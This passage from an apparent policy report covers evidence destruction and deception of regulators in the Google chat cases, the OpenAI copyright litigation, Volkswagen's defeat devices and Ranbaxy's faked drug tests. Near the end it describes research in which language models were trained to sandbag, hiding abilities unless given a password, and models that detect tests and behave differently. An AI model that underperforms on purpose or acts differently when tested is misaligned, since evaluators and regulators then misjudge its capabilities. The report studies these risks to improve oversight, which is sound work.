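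Judge James Donato held a hearing on the missing chats in San Francisco in January 2023. Google argued that it had taken reasonable steps and that the rule does not demand perfection. It also argued that the plaintiffs had suffered no harm, because they could not explain why the chats would contain anything that was not in the many e-mails, contracts and presentations it had handed over. Edelman's *Google Discovery Violations in Epic Games v. Google* reproduces these arguments. The claim of no harm is hard to rebut directly because nobody can quote the deleted messages. But employees may use chat for things they would not put in an e-mail. Google trained its staff to "communicate with care", and eDiscovery Today's *Google Sanctioned for Google Chat Spoliation* (2023) reports that in several surviving messages employees worried about having to disclose chats in a lawsuit.

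Google had also told the court that it could not change the chat settings of individual employees. The evidence showed that it could, and Legal Dive reports that Donato concluded the statement "was not truthful". Without that evidence, the court might have attributed the deletion to a limitation of the software.

In March, Donato (2023) found in *In re Google Play Store Antitrust Litigation* that Google had intended to deprive its opponents of the chats. He objected to Google's conduct after the lawsuits arrived, not to the 24-hour setting itself, and Courthouse News quotes him as saying that Google was "perfectly free" to choose any retention period. He ordered Google to pay the plaintiffs' costs in pursuing the issue and postponed any further sanction until he had seen what other evidence emerged. In December 2023, at the end of Epic's trial, he told the jury it could infer that the deleted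 chats would have been unfavourable to Google. The jury found for Epic on every claim, although nobody can tell how much the instruction contributed.

### Why three judges responded differently

The same chat policy came up in two antitrust cases that the US Justice Department brought against Google. Judge Amit Mehta heard the internet search case in Washington, and Judge Leonie Brinkema heard the advertising technology case in Virginia.

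| Judge, case and year | Who decided the facts | Response to the lost chats |
|---|---|---|
| Donato, app store, 2023 | Jury | Found intent, awarded costs and allowed an adverse inference |
| Mehta, search, 2024 | Judge | Imposed no sanction but warned Google and other companies |
| Brinkema, advertising technology, 2025 | Judge | Imposed no sanction but said the conduct might well deserve one |

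Mehta was about as critical of Google as Donato had been. In his opinion, he expressed surprise at the lengths to which Google went to avoid leaving a paper trail, and warned that a company that relies on its employees to identify and preserve evidence does so "at its own peril". Brinkema criticised Google's systemic disregard of the rules on preserving evidence and its misuse of legal privilege.

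The main difference was practical, because Donato had a jury that needed instructions on what to make of the missing messages, while Mehta and Brinkema decided the facts themselves. Both relied on the remaining documents and testimony to find Google liable for illegal monopolies. Mehta said that sanctions would not change his assessment of liability, and Brinkema saw no need for an adverse inference once she had ruled against Google without one. Donato had also settled the question of intent before trial, after hearing witnesses on it.

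This is a sensible way to decide a lawsuit but a poor way to discourage deletion. The court may see no need for a sanction if plenty of evidence survives, and the company may win if very little does. Google lost all three cases despite deleting chats, but the missing messages might have supported wider findings or tougher remedies. In the two government cases, it received no additional penalty for deleting them.

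In January 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, updated the standard wording of their preservation letters and demands for documents. The new wording expressly covers workplace tools such as Slack and Microsoft Teams, and apps such as Signal that can delete messages automatically. The agencies presented this as a clarification, since companies already had to preserve such messages. But a company that receives one of these letters can no longer plausibly say it thought chats were exempt. A Justice Department official added that failing to produce such messages could lead to criminal obstruction charges.

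### The order to keep ChatGPT conversations

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had copied its articles to train AI models and that ChatGPT sometimes reproduced those articles. Other publishers and groups of authors brought similar suits, which the courts later combined in New York. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang handles disputes over evidence, and District Judge Sidney Stein reviews her rulings when a party objects.

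ChatGPT's output logs, the stored conversations between users and the model, could show how often it reproduced articles. OpenAI normally deleted a conversation within about 30 days if the user asked it to or had chosen a "temporary" chat. In January 2025 the publishers asked Wang to stop these deletions. According to Law360's *OpenAI: ChatGPT Output Preservation 'Unprecedented' Privacy Violation*, she refused to order OpenAI to keep all the conversations, but asked whether it could separate out those it could lawfully save, or make them anonymous. The publishers tried again in May, and on 13 May she ordered the company from then on to set aside and keep every output log it would normally have deleted. Three days later she declined to reconsider but left OpenAI free to ask again (*In re Open AI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*, 2025).

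The order was broad enough to cover conversations about medical problems, marriages and legal troubles, which had nothing to do with newspapers, and it included conversations that users had asked OpenAI to delete. Those users were not parties to the case. OpenAI argued that the order forced it to break its privacy commitments, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that it set a bad precedent. Stein left the order in place that June.

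The publishers and OpenAI eventually agreed to end the general order. OpenAI's obligation to save newly deleted data across the service stopped on 26 September 2025, after about four and a half months, and Wang approved the agreement in October. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already saved and continue preserving conversations from certain accounts the publishers had identified. A narrower order from the beginning would have affected far fewer people, but OpenAI would have had to identify the relevant conversations, which it said it could not do.

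Keeping conversations creates different risks from disclosing them. Stored conversations are vulnerable to hackers and later legal demands, even if the opposing lawyers never see them. Disclosure gives them to people whose job is to read them. The dispute over disclosure continued after the preservation order ended.

The publishers had first asked for 120 million logs, then accepted OpenAI's proposal of 20 million with identifying details removed. OpenAI later resisted handing over the whole sample. In a November 2025 letter, OpenAI (2025) said the publishers had conceded that at least 99.99 per cent of the logs were irrelevant, and it accused them of trying to back away from that concession. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law* (2025) argued that disclosure on this scale was disproportionate to the needs of the case.

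Wang accepted that the privacy concerns were sincere, but thought that removing identifying details and restricting access under a protective order addressed them, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports. Stein agreed in January 2026. He considered users' privacy interest weaker than that of people whose phones the government had tapped, because users had voluntarily given their conversations to OpenAI, which kept them in the normal course of business. That reasoning is weaker for temporary chats, because someone who chooses one does not expect the company to keep it.

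Privacy protection can also make evidence useless. OpenAI first produced the sample in December 2025 with about 19 billion redactions applied by an AI tool, or roughly 950 for each of the 20 million logs. Wang called the result "unusable", and OpenAI delivered a less heavily redacted version on 22 January 2026, about a week before the period for gathering facts ended. In March she ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs that predated its filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

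### Did OpenAI break the order?

The publishers asked Wang for sanctions in July 2026, accusing OpenAI of deleting billions of conversations after the Times sued and of continuing to do so after the May 2025 order (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20-million sample, to find that the logs contain (or would have contained) substantial copying of their articles, and to tell the jury so. They also want to recover their costs.

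OpenAI disputes these allegations. MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026) reports that OpenAI accused the publishers of seeking an "end run around proving their case" and said it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars providing evidence. OpenAI also described the alleged conduct as routine in heavily contested litigation, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026). As of early December 2026, the court does not appear to have ruled on the motion. Hendrix's *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (2026) reports that in September the parties asked Stein to decide without a trial whether the training was lawful, and that he has accepted 56 briefs from outside groups.

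The publishers' complaints vary in strength. They say OpenAI made tens of billions of conversations unsearchable by compressing them on at least 24 occasions. But the compressed files still exist, and OpenAI drew the sample of 20 million conversations from them. Rule 37(e) covers only records that a party has lost and cannot restore, so this complaint looks more like a dispute about cost.

Deletions before May 2025 fall under Rule 37(e) if OpenAI should have kept the conversations. The Times asked OpenAI in January 2024 to preserve ChatGPT's output, so the company would struggle to argue that it did not know the logs were relevant. Intent is harder to prove because OpenAI was following a deletion policy it had promised to users, an innocent explanation that Google lacked for its staff chats.

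Deletions after the order may be the most serious, because the publishers can use Rule 37(b) and do not have to prove intent to deprive. They say that over a million logs chosen for the sample disappeared before OpenAI produced it, and that OpenAI replaced these and another 731,402 that it lost to a "processing error". Together these make up almost 9 per cent of the sample, slightly less than the 10 per cent the publishers claim elsewhere in the motion. They also say that OpenAI's witness, Vincent Monaco, testified that the company considered how to comply, then took no steps because it would be difficult. The public copy of the motion redacts the testimony, so outsiders cannot judge whether that summary is fair. Wang said in February 2026 that there was an "ongoing issue" about whether OpenAI had complied.

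The effect of the missing logs depends on whether deleted conversations resemble the rest. Suppose one in 10,000 surviving logs contains copied news text, and OpenAI replaced 5 per cent of the original sample because of deletions. If people delete conversations at random, the replacements make no difference. If deleted conversations were ten times as likely to contain copied text, the true rate would be 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45 per 10,000, and the sample would understate the copying by almost a third. Wang ordered a sampling of logs still in OpenAI's short-term storage to study the effect of deletion, but the results are blacked out too.

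The publishers' other main accusation concerns OpenAI's statements about its ability to search its data. In September 2024 its lawyers told the court that it had no tools to search its training data efficiently. In May 2025 Monaco declared that it had no way to search a large set of output logs for particular content, and that even a prototype would need a dedicated engineer. The publishers say OpenAI had already built such tools for an internal programme called Project Giraffe, and that by June 2023 it had collected 78 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI's position was that it used Giraffe to answer a different question from the one the publishers were asking. Both accounts could be true, since a tool that estimates how often a model repeats its training data may not find every article from a given newspaper.

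An investigator without access to the company's code has little chance of settling such a disagreement. Settling this one took a second deposition (sworn questioning before trial), which Wang ordered after finding that OpenAI's objections had "impeded, delayed and frustrated" the first. The publishers had also inspected training data on locked-down machines that OpenAI ran. In November 2024 they told the court that OpenAI engineers had erased the publishers' programs and search results from one of the machines. Even if the erasure was an accident, it gives regulators a reason to keep their own copies of their work.

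The cost of preservation is hard to assess because most of OpenAI's estimates are confidential. One exception is its estimate that removing identifying details from 20 million conversations would take three to four weeks, with an engineer spending a fifth of their time on it. That is less than one working week of labour, plus computing costs, but the estimate excludes the work of retrieving and decompressing the logs.

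### The deleted book datasets

The authors' dispute concerns training data that OpenAI deleted before anyone had sued it. In 2018 an employee downloaded pirated books from the website Library Genesis, or LibGen. OpenAI made two datasets from them, Books1 and Books2, and used both to train GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. It deleted the datasets in mid-2022, about a year before the authors' first suits.

*Opinion & Order* (Stein, 2026) recounts how OpenAI changed its stated reasons for deleting the datasets. In March 2024 OpenAI's lawyers told the authors that the company had deleted them "due to their non-use", and repeated this to the court in April. In January 2025 an OpenAI lawyer, Michael Trinh, testified that legal counsel had been involved in the decision, and the company then refused to answer further questions on the grounds that the answers were privileged. In June it withdrew its earlier filings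 and replaced them with versions that left out the reference to non-use. By the end of July it was saying that it did not believe there were any non-privileged reasons.

The authors suing OpenAI allege in a court filing that the company consulted its outside litigation lawyers before the deletion, and that these are the only training datasets it says it has ever deleted (*In Re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, 2025). OpenAI (2025) responds that no model it currently offers was trained on LibGen books, and that GPT-3.5, the last model trained on them, had been removed from ChatGPT by early 2023.

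Non-use is a plausible reason to delete old data, but saving storage space could hardly have mattered. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 put the two datasets at 67 billion tokens combined, tokens being the fragments of words that a model reads. At about four characters each, that is roughly 270 gigabytes of text, which would fit on an ordinary external hard drive.

In November 2025 Wang ruled that OpenAI had lost its privilege over its 2022 communications about the deletion. She ruled this way because OpenAI had given non-use as a reason for the deletion while claiming that all its reasons were privileged, had kept changing its position, and had put its good faith in question by denying that it infringed copyright wilfully. Sterne Kessler's *Privilege Preserved* notes that she ordered OpenAI to hand over the communications and make its in-house lawyers available for questioning.

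Stein reversed this on 6 February 2026. He reasoned that the phrase "due to non-use" revealed no legal advice, so disclosing it could not waive privilege. He found that OpenAI had consistently claimed privilege over its lawyers' advice, even if it had described its position clumsily and had wrongly told Trinh not to answer a question about non-privileged facts. Denying wilful infringement is also different from claiming to have acted in good faith, because the authors have to prove wilfulness. At a hearing in January, however, he had said that OpenAI's shifting account was "not a good look", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Bid to Shield Lawyer Messages Vexes Copyright Judge* (2026).

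To keep the messages private, OpenAI promised not to argue that it believed its conduct was lawful. Damages can reach $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, whereas a successful good-faith defence can reduce them to $200. OpenAI can still dispute wilfulness with other facts, but it cannot have employees testify that they thought they were acting legally.

The authors also relied on the crime-fraud exception, which removes privilege from communications that further a crime or fraud. To use it, they had to show probable cause that the communications about the deletion furthered a crime and that someone intended them to help commit or conceal it. Wang read a sample of the documents in private and decided the authors had not shown this, and Stein agreed. He thought her conclusion was especially well founded because OpenAI had recovered and handed over copies of the datasets. The authors say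 those copies are incomplete.

The recovered copies also weaken any claim under Rule 37(e), which would now cover only the parts still missing. To get an adverse inference, the authors would have to prove that OpenAI should have expected a lawsuit in mid-2022 and that it intended to deprive them of evidence. The advice of litigation lawyers might be the best evidence on both points, but it is privileged. The EU's antitrust rules would not give messages with in-house lawyers this protection. In July 2026 the authors were planning a separate motion about the lost data, but it is unclear whether they filed it.

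A developer that discovers pirated books in its training data may be destroying evidence if it deletes them, but keeping them may itself be unlawful. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang rules v. OpenAI again, holding waived attorney client privilege* (2025) notes that Judge William Alsup faulted Anthropic for storing such books permanently in a library. A sealed copy that only outside lawyers can open would preserve the evidence without leaving the books available for training, but the law does not clearly protect a company that keeps one.

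### Duties that begin before a dispute

A duty to keep records that starts only when a company expects a lawsuit is least effective against early deletion. A developer with good lawyers may recognise a legal risk before anyone outside the company does, and delete the records while it can still say it expected no lawsuit. A standing duty to keep records avoids arguments about what the company expected and when. For example, a rule requiring developers to keep their training data for five years after releasing a model would have made OpenAI's 2022 deletion a violation, whatever its reasons.

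American stockbrokers already have such a duty. They must keep their business communications for at least three years, whether or not anyone is suing or investigating them. In December 2021 JPMorgan's brokerage firm agreed to pay the Securities and Exchange Commission $125 million because it had not kept business messages that employees sent on WhatsApp and personal phones. The regulator did not have to show what the messages said or that anyone had meant to hide them.

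A standing duty to keep records also helps plaintiffs in later lawsuits. *Rule 37(e)*, another article in *Judicature*, explains that a court may infer intent if a company knew of a separate legal duty to keep records, normally obeyed it and then broke it. If the duty exists to protect people like the plaintiff, breaking it may also persuade a court that the company should have foreseen the lawsuit. Authors would benefit from this only if the record-keeping law aimed to protect copyright holders, and a law about dangerous AI abilities probably would not have that aim.

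The drawback is that a standing duty applies to every company, including honest ones. The ChatGPT order gave some idea of how intrusive a badly drafted duty could be. Safety investigators would rarely need every user's conversations. They would more often need training datasets, test results, records of which model version a company released, and the logs surrounding a known incident. These are far smaller and usually less private than the full set of user logs, although training data can contain personal information too. An investigator who needs more can ask for it by name and date, as the AI Office can when it orders a developer to retain documents.

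Developers will always have to delete some data, for instance when a court or a privacy law requires it. They could then keep a record of what they deleted, when, why and who approved it. If the law required that record, a developer would find it much harder to argue that its reasons existed only in confidential conversations with its lawyers.

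## Volkswagen's deception of emissions regulators

The German carmaker Volkswagen deceived emissions regulators even though they could test its cars themselves instead of relying on its records. Between 2009 and 2015, Volkswagen and its subsidiaries sold about 585,000 diesel vehicles in the United States with software that ran the full pollution controls only during official tests. When regulators learned that the cars polluted far more on the road than in tests, employees gave them false explanations for more than a year. As the company prepared to confess, about 40 employees deleted thousands of documents.

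### How a defeat device works

A carmaker cannot sell a model in the United States without a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). California's regulator, the California Air Resources Board (CARB), issues a separate approval. The carmaker must describe and justify in its application anything that adjusts the emissions controls in response to conditions such as speed or temperature. Some adjustments are legitimate, such as those that protect the engine from damage. An adjustment that weakens the controls in normal driving without such a justification is a "defeat device", and the EPA will not certify a vehicle that has one.

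The official test takes place on rollers in a laboratory and follows a published sequence of speeds, which makes results comparable between cars. The fixed sequence also allowed Volkswagen's engineers to write software that recognised it. In the US Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*, Volkswagen accepted as true that the engine met the American limit on nitrogen oxides (NOx), a group of harmful gases, when the software detected a test. On the road, emissions were sometimes 35 times the limit.

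Work on the software began in 2006, after managers realised they could not build a diesel that met the new American limits and still attracted enough buyers. Some engineers objected, but at a meeting that November a manager told them to go ahead and, in effect, not to get caught. Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi cheated on its larger 3.0-litre engines partly to save luggage space, because cleaning the exhaust properly would have used more urea solution and required a bigger tank.

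By 2012, parts were failing in customers' cars. Engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on the road, which put too much stress on the exhaust system. They used a document about the software to explain this to two senior managers, who each told them to destroy the document. The engineers then made the software better at detecting tests by having it check whether anyone was turning the steering wheel, since nobody steers during a test on rollers. During maintenance, Volkswagen added this feature to cars already on the road, and it told regulators that the update was meant to improve the vehicles.

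### From the road tests to the confession

Researchers exposed Volkswagen's fraud by accident. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, paid West Virginia University about $70,000 to measure the emissions of three diesel cars on American roads. It expected the cars to pass and hoped to show European governments that clean diesels were possible. The university's team drove the cars around California with portable measuring equipment on board. All three had passed the standard test in a CARB laboratory, but on the road the two Volkswagens emitted up to about 40 times the NOx limit.

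Volkswagen learned of the results in March 2014 and formed a task force to handle the regulators' questions. In April, task force members gave a manager a presentation on what the company might have to pay if regulators found the software, including a substantial fine for each vehicle. Managers decided to conceal the software while appearing to cooperate. This fits the prediction that high fines encourage concealment, although the managers also had their own careers to protect.

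In October 2014 Volkswagen employees told CARB that driving patterns and various technical problems explained the difference. That December the company announced a voluntary recall to fix the supposed fault. CARB tested repaired cars in the laboratory and on the road, and found that the recall had made little difference. It then ran its own test on the rollers, repeating one part of the official sequence over and over, and saw NOx emissions rise as the test went on, which none of Volkswagen's explanations accounted for.

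The regulators then threatened not to certify Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models. On 18 August 2015, managers approved a script for the next day's meeting with CARB. The script continued to hide the software because they hoped to win certification. At the meeting, one employee disobeyed instructions and told CARB that some cars treated their emissions differently on test rollers than on the road. On 3 September, a senior manager formally admitted that the 2.0-litre cars had a defeat device, but falsely implied that he had only just learned of it. The EPA made the violation public on 18 September.

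Even then, Volkswagen had not told the whole truth. In November the EPA accused it of fitting a defeat device to its 3.0-litre engines too, and the company publicly denied the accusation. Audi admitted to a defeat device 17 days later, under questioning, and conceded in July 2016 that parts of two undisclosed programs met the legal definition of one. Regulators could therefore infer little about the other products from a confession about one, and they were right to keep testing.

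### Deleting files before the preservation notice

Volkswagen's American lawyers prepared a notice telling staff to preserve documents about diesel emissions and sent the text to an in-house lawyer in Germany on 26 August 2015. The American subsidiary issued its notice two days later, and the German parent issued its own on 1 September.

Employees in Germany deleted files before the preservation notice went out. On 27 August the in-house lawyer told engineers that the notice was imminent and that they should check their documents. Several took this as a hint to delete, and he repeated the advice on 31 August. After the notice went out, at least two employees asked an outside engineering firm to delete its copies. A senior manager asked his assistant to throw away a hard drive that he had obtained from a colleague's office and that contained managers' e-mails. In mid-September the lawyer advised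 staff to keep new data on USB sticks and to save only final versions on the company's system, and only if necessary.

Employees of both Volkswagen and Audi deleted documents to protect the companies and themselves. They had learned of the preservation notice in advance, so they knew which documents mattered and how long they had to delete them. It would be safer for a company's IT staff to copy the relevant accounts before notifying the people who use them.

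Volkswagen recovered many of the files during an internal investigation and reported the deletions to prosecutors itself. This was unusual. At International Flavors & Fragrances, for example, European inspectors found the deletion before the company mentioned it. Volkswagen had already admitted the main violation by this time, so hiding the deletions would have protected little and risked its credit for cooperation.

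### The plea, the monitor and the prison sentences

In March 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing cars using false statements. It paid a criminal fine of $2.8 billion and civil penalties of $1.5 billion, together the largest amount the US government had ever levied on a carmaker, according to the Los Angeles Times (2017). The newspaper put the total cost of the scandal at about $21 billion, including repairs and buybacks. By June 2020 the total had reached $33.3 billion.

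The plea agreement also required Volkswagen to hire an independent monitor for three years. Prosecutors chose the monitor from candidates the company proposed, and Volkswagen could not employ that person for at least two years afterwards. The monitor could see documents, enter facilities and interview employees, although the company could still claim legal privilege. Volkswagen had to carry out the monitor's recommendations within 150 days or propose an alternative. If the monitor found a possible new defeat device or a materially false statement to an American authority, and senior management was involved, the agreement favoured the monitor telling prosecutors before telling the company.

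The monitor gave prosecutors a source inside the company whose job did not depend on selling cars. But the monitor's task was to prevent another fraud, not to investigate the original one, and the agreement allowed the monitor to rely on Volkswagen's own audits and studies if they seemed sound.

The German engineering firm IAV, which helped to develop the software, pleaded guilty to conspiracy and paid $35 million, which prosecutors had reduced because the firm could not afford more. The US Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* with IAV required the firm to report any evidence of false statements to regulators or obstruction of an American investigation. At the end of the reporting period, its chief executive and finance chief had to certify that it had done so, and knowingly signing a false certificate would be a crime. Having to sign makes it harder for executives to claim that they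 did not know about misconduct, and gives them a reason to ask their staff about it.

Two Volkswagen employees went to prison in the United States. James Liang, an engineer who had worked on the software, received a 40-month sentence in August 2017. Oliver Schmidt, who had run the company's environmental office in Michigan and helped mislead CARB in the summer of 2015, received seven years that December. Most of the other defendants were in Germany, which does not normally extradite its citizens to the United States.

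In May 2025 a court in Braunschweig convicted four former Volkswagen managers and employees of fraud after a trial of almost four years. It sentenced one to four and a half years in prison and another to two years and seven months, and gave the other two suspended sentences. The verdict is under appeal. The Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *VW-Abgasaffäre* reports that a fifth and last major trial, of six more defendants, opened on 24 November 2026, with hearings scheduled until December 2028. Unlike a fine, a prison sentence cannot be passed on to shareholders, but it deters less if it comes a decade after the lie.

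### How much did obstruction cost?

The court did not divide the $2.8 billion fine among the three crimes. The obstruction count, which covered the destruction of documents, carried a maximum fine of $500,000, while the other two allowed a fine of up to twice the gain or loss. Prosecutors charged the lies to regulators as part of the conspiracy, along with the cheating itself, so there is no separate figure for the false explanations of 2014 and 2015.

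The sentencing calculation offers another way to estimate how much obstruction cost Volkswagen. Prosecutors set the base amount at about $8.5 billion, half the loss they attributed to the crime. They halved the loss because either side might have lost at trial, much as the deterrence condition multiplies the fine by p. They then gave Volkswagen a "culpability score", which determines what multiple of the base amount the company must pay. Volkswagen started with five points, gained five because senior staff of a very large organisation were involved and three for obstruction, and lost two for cooperating and accepting responsibility.

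Without the three points for obstruction, Volkswagen's culpability score would have been 8 instead of 11, and the minimum fine multiplier under the federal sentencing guidelines would have been 1.6 instead of 2.

| Step in the calculation | With obstruction | Without obstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability score | 11 | 8 |
| Minimum multiplier | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Minimum fine | $17.1 billion | $13.7 billion |
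| After a discount of about 19% for cooperation | $13.8 billion | $11.0 billion |
| After an $11 billion credit for civil settlements | $2.8 billion | about $0.04 billion |

In the last row, obstruction appears to account for almost the entire criminal fine, mostly because the credit for compensating car owners and paying for pollution reduction is subtracted last. Prosecutors would very likely have demanded more than $40 million even if nobody had deleted anything. Dividing the fine in proportion to the minimum amounts instead attributes a fifth of it, or $560 million, to obstruction. Neither number is a finding by the court, and Volkswagen accepted the total without endorsing the calculation.

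The more reliable result is that obstruction raised the minimum fine by a quarter before discounts and credits. If O is a quarter of F and p is 0.8 as before, the deterrence condition implies that investigators must catch 64 per cent of deceptions to deter them, close to the 62 per cent for the European Commission's surcharge on Sony. The increase is proportionally smaller for the worst offenders, because the multiplier stops rising at a score of ten. For a company with five points, three more for obstruction would raise the minimum by 60 per cent.

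### What broke the deception

The road tests mattered most. Without them, regulators would have had no reason to ask questions, because Volkswagen had certified that its cars complied and the cars passed the official test. European authorities had similar measurements earlier but did much less with them. In 2011 the European Commission's research centre reported that recent diesel cars emitted an average of 0.62 grams of NOx per kilometre on the road, against a limit of 0.18. Two years later it warned that cars could detect a laboratory test. The Commission and national governments could not agree on who should act, and sales continued.

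CARB and the EPA were willing to withhold approval of the 2016 models, and Volkswagen could not sell the cars without it. The regulators did not have to prove fraud to do this. Admitting the deception would not have won approval, since a car with a defeat device could not get a certificate. The threat worked because a lie that failed to convince the regulators would not win approval either. A company facing a fine can profit from delay, whereas a company waiting for approval loses sales every week that the regulator remains unconvinced.

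The same threat failed against Audi. In January 2015 CARB refused to approve the 2016 models with 3.0-litre engines until Audi confirmed that they did not share the 2.0-litre cars' problem. On 24 March Audi employees falsely gave that assurance, and CARB approved the models the next day. With the 2.0-litre cars, the regulators had checked the company's explanations against their own tests and rejected them. Withholding approval is therefore only as effective as the regulator's means of checking the company's answers, and if the regulator accepts them unchecked, it gives the company another reason to lie.

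The effect of the employee who spoke on 19 August is less clear. Managers had approved a script for further concealment the day before, so they were evidently not planning to confess at that meeting. But CARB's tests had already ruled out their explanations, and a refusal to approve the cars would have cost Volkswagen more as the new model year went on. The employee probably brought the confession forward by weeks or months. He also told CARB the reason for its results, which it could not have learned from exhaust measurements alone. Engineers had objected internally in 2006 and again around 2013, and managers overruled them both times. If those engineers had had a protected way to contact the EPA, the fraud might have ended before Volkswagen sold any of the affected cars.

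### What regulators changed

A week after it accused Volkswagen, the EPA told all carmakers that it might test their vehicles using any driving pattern and conditions they could reasonably encounter in normal use. It did not publish the new tests, because programmers cannot easily write software to recognise a test sequence they have never seen. However, companies may find it harder to prepare honestly for an unpredictable test, and may dispute whether the conditions were fair.

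The European Union added a road test with portable equipment, which it applied to newly approved models from September 2017 and to all new cars two years later. It first allowed cars to emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory NOx limit on the road, then lowered this to 1.43 times. Governments justified the margin on the grounds that portable equipment is less precise, but the initial figure also gave manufacturers time to redesign their cars.

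A second EU law, in force since September 2020, deals with cars already on sale. Each country must run at least one check for every 40,000 new vehicles registered in the previous year. The European Commission can also test cars itself, order recalls across the EU and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per vehicle. The EU therefore depends less on national authorities, which may be reluctant to act against a large local employer.

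The road test appears to have worked for the pollutants it covers. Roadside sensors in European cities have measured much lower NOx emissions from diesels approved under it than from earlier models. Better exhaust technology also became available in those years, but manufacturers had little reason to use it fully while they only had to pass a laboratory test. By contrast, the EU still sets its carbon dioxide limits using laboratory results. The International Council on Clean Transportation found that new cars in Germany emitted about 8 per cent more carbon dioxide on the road than in the laboratory in 2018, and 14 per cent more in 2022.

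It is harder to show that Volkswagen's punishment deterred other companies. In 2023 the American engine maker Cummins agreed to pay a civil penalty of $1.675 billion, the largest ever under the Clean Air Act, over alleged defeat devices in about 630,000 pickup trucks, but did not admit wrongdoing. The trucks included models from 2019, two years after Volkswagen pleaded guilty. The settlement suggests that regulators had become better at finding such software, and that Volkswagen's prosecution had not led every manufacturer to remove it.

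American enforcement has since weakened. In June 2025 Congress and President Trump revoked California's permission to apply several of its stricter vehicle rules, including one on NOx from heavy trucks. California sued. That November Trump pardoned a Wyoming mechanic who had gone to prison for disabling emissions controls on trucks. In January 2026 the Justice Department said it would no longer bring criminal charges for tampering with the diagnostic systems that monitor those controls.

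These decisions mostly help mechanics and sellers of modification kits. A carmaker that lied to the EPA today could still face charges of conspiracy or obstruction, which formed the core of the case against Volkswagen. But if companies infer from these decisions that prosecution has become less likely in general, existing fines will deter them less.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Developers can build something close to a defeat device into an AI model. In a 2024 paper on "sandbagging" (deliberately underperforming on a test), Teun van der Weij and colleagues trained language models to hide particular abilities unless the user supplied a password. The models scored poorly on questions about dangerous knowledge without the password and much better with it. A tester who did not have the password would have underestimated the models' abilities, just as the EPA underestimated Volkswagen's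 emissions.

A published set of test questions has the same weakness as a published driving sequence, because a developer can train a model to treat those questions differently. Unpredictable tests, and measurements taken during ordinary use, should therefore help with AI too. Repeated testing after release should also help, since a developer can change a model in an update as easily as Volkswagen changed its cars' software.

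The comparison is weaker on intent, because Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to cheat and left e-mails about it, whereas an AI model can learn to distinguish tests from ordinary use without anyone intending it. Joe Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models could often tell whether a conversation came from a test, though less accurately than people could. If such a model behaves more safely when it detects a test, the developer may report the result in good faith, and a penalty for lying will not help. An investigator also cannot simply read through a model's billions of numerical settings to find the part that recognises a test, as an engineer can with a car's software.

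Dangerous capabilities in AI models are also harder to measure than car emissions. NOx has a legal limit in grams per mile, and a university team could establish a violation with portable equipment and two cars. There is no comparable unit for a model's ability to help someone build a weapon, and test scores depend on the harness used to run the model. Outside testers can also buy and keep a car, but they can often reach a model only through the developer's online interface, so checking that they tested the same model the public uses is a separate technical problem.

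Regulators of AI also lack the leverage that the EPA had over Volkswagen, which needed the agency's approval before it could sell its cars. Neither American federal law nor the EU's AI Act generally requires a developer to obtain approval before releasing a general-purpose AI model, so a regulator with doubts about one usually has to justify stopping sales of a product that people already use. An approval requirement would make the developer justify the release instead, but it would also delay honest developers. And it would achieve little if officials could not test what developers told them, as Audi's success in misleading CARB shows.

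## Ranbaxy and unannounced inspections of drug factories

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether to approve a generic drug, a cheaper copy of a brand-name medicine, largely based on tests that the manufacturer runs and reports. Ranbaxy, once India's biggest drug company, made up many of its results. Soon after Ranbaxy pleaded guilty, the FDA began inspecting Indian factories with almost no warning. Those inspections provide some of the best evidence of what inspectors miss when a company knows they are coming.

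### Ranbaxy's invented test results

*Dirty medicine*, by the journalist Eban (2013), describes an internal investigation at Ranbaxy. In August 2004 the new head of research asked Dinesh Thakur, who managed research information, to find out how much of the company's data was real. Thakur's team went through Ranbaxy's drug applications region by region and found fabricated results for products in dozens of countries. The head of research took the findings to a committee of the board, which did nothing. Thakur left the company in 2005 and wrote to the FDA that August under a false name.

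Some of the false data concerned stability tests, which show how long a drug keeps its strength. A manufacturer stores samples at a set temperature and tests them at fixed intervals, such as after three, six and nine months. *Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty to Felony Charges in Largest False Claims Case Ever* (Gaffney, 2013) reports that Ranbaxy later admitted giving the FDA false dates for these tests. It had tested some batches weeks or months later than it said, and had run tests that should have been months apart on the same day or within a few days. In the meantime it had kept samples in a refrigerator without telling the agency. Cold slows the decay of most drugs, so the results did not reliably show how long the tablets would last outside a refrigerator.

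Ranbaxy put these dates in annual reports it filed in 2006 and 2007, after Thakur had alerted the FDA and inspectors had begun asking questions. Evidently the investigation didn't get the company to tell the truth. Federal agents searched its American offices in February 2007. In 2008 the FDA banned imports of about 30 Ranbaxy drugs, according to Business Standard, but the criminal case took almost five more years.

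In May 2013 Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies, three for making and selling substandard drugs and four for making false statements to the FDA. The company paid $150 million in criminal penalties and $350 million to settle civil claims, according to the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG, *Generic Drug Manufacturer Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty and Agrees to pay $500 Million*, 2013). The civil claims covered sales to government health programmes up to September 2010, five years after Thakur first wrote to the FDA. Prosecutors charged no executives, so nobody at Ranbaxy faced prison, whereas Volkswagen employees did.

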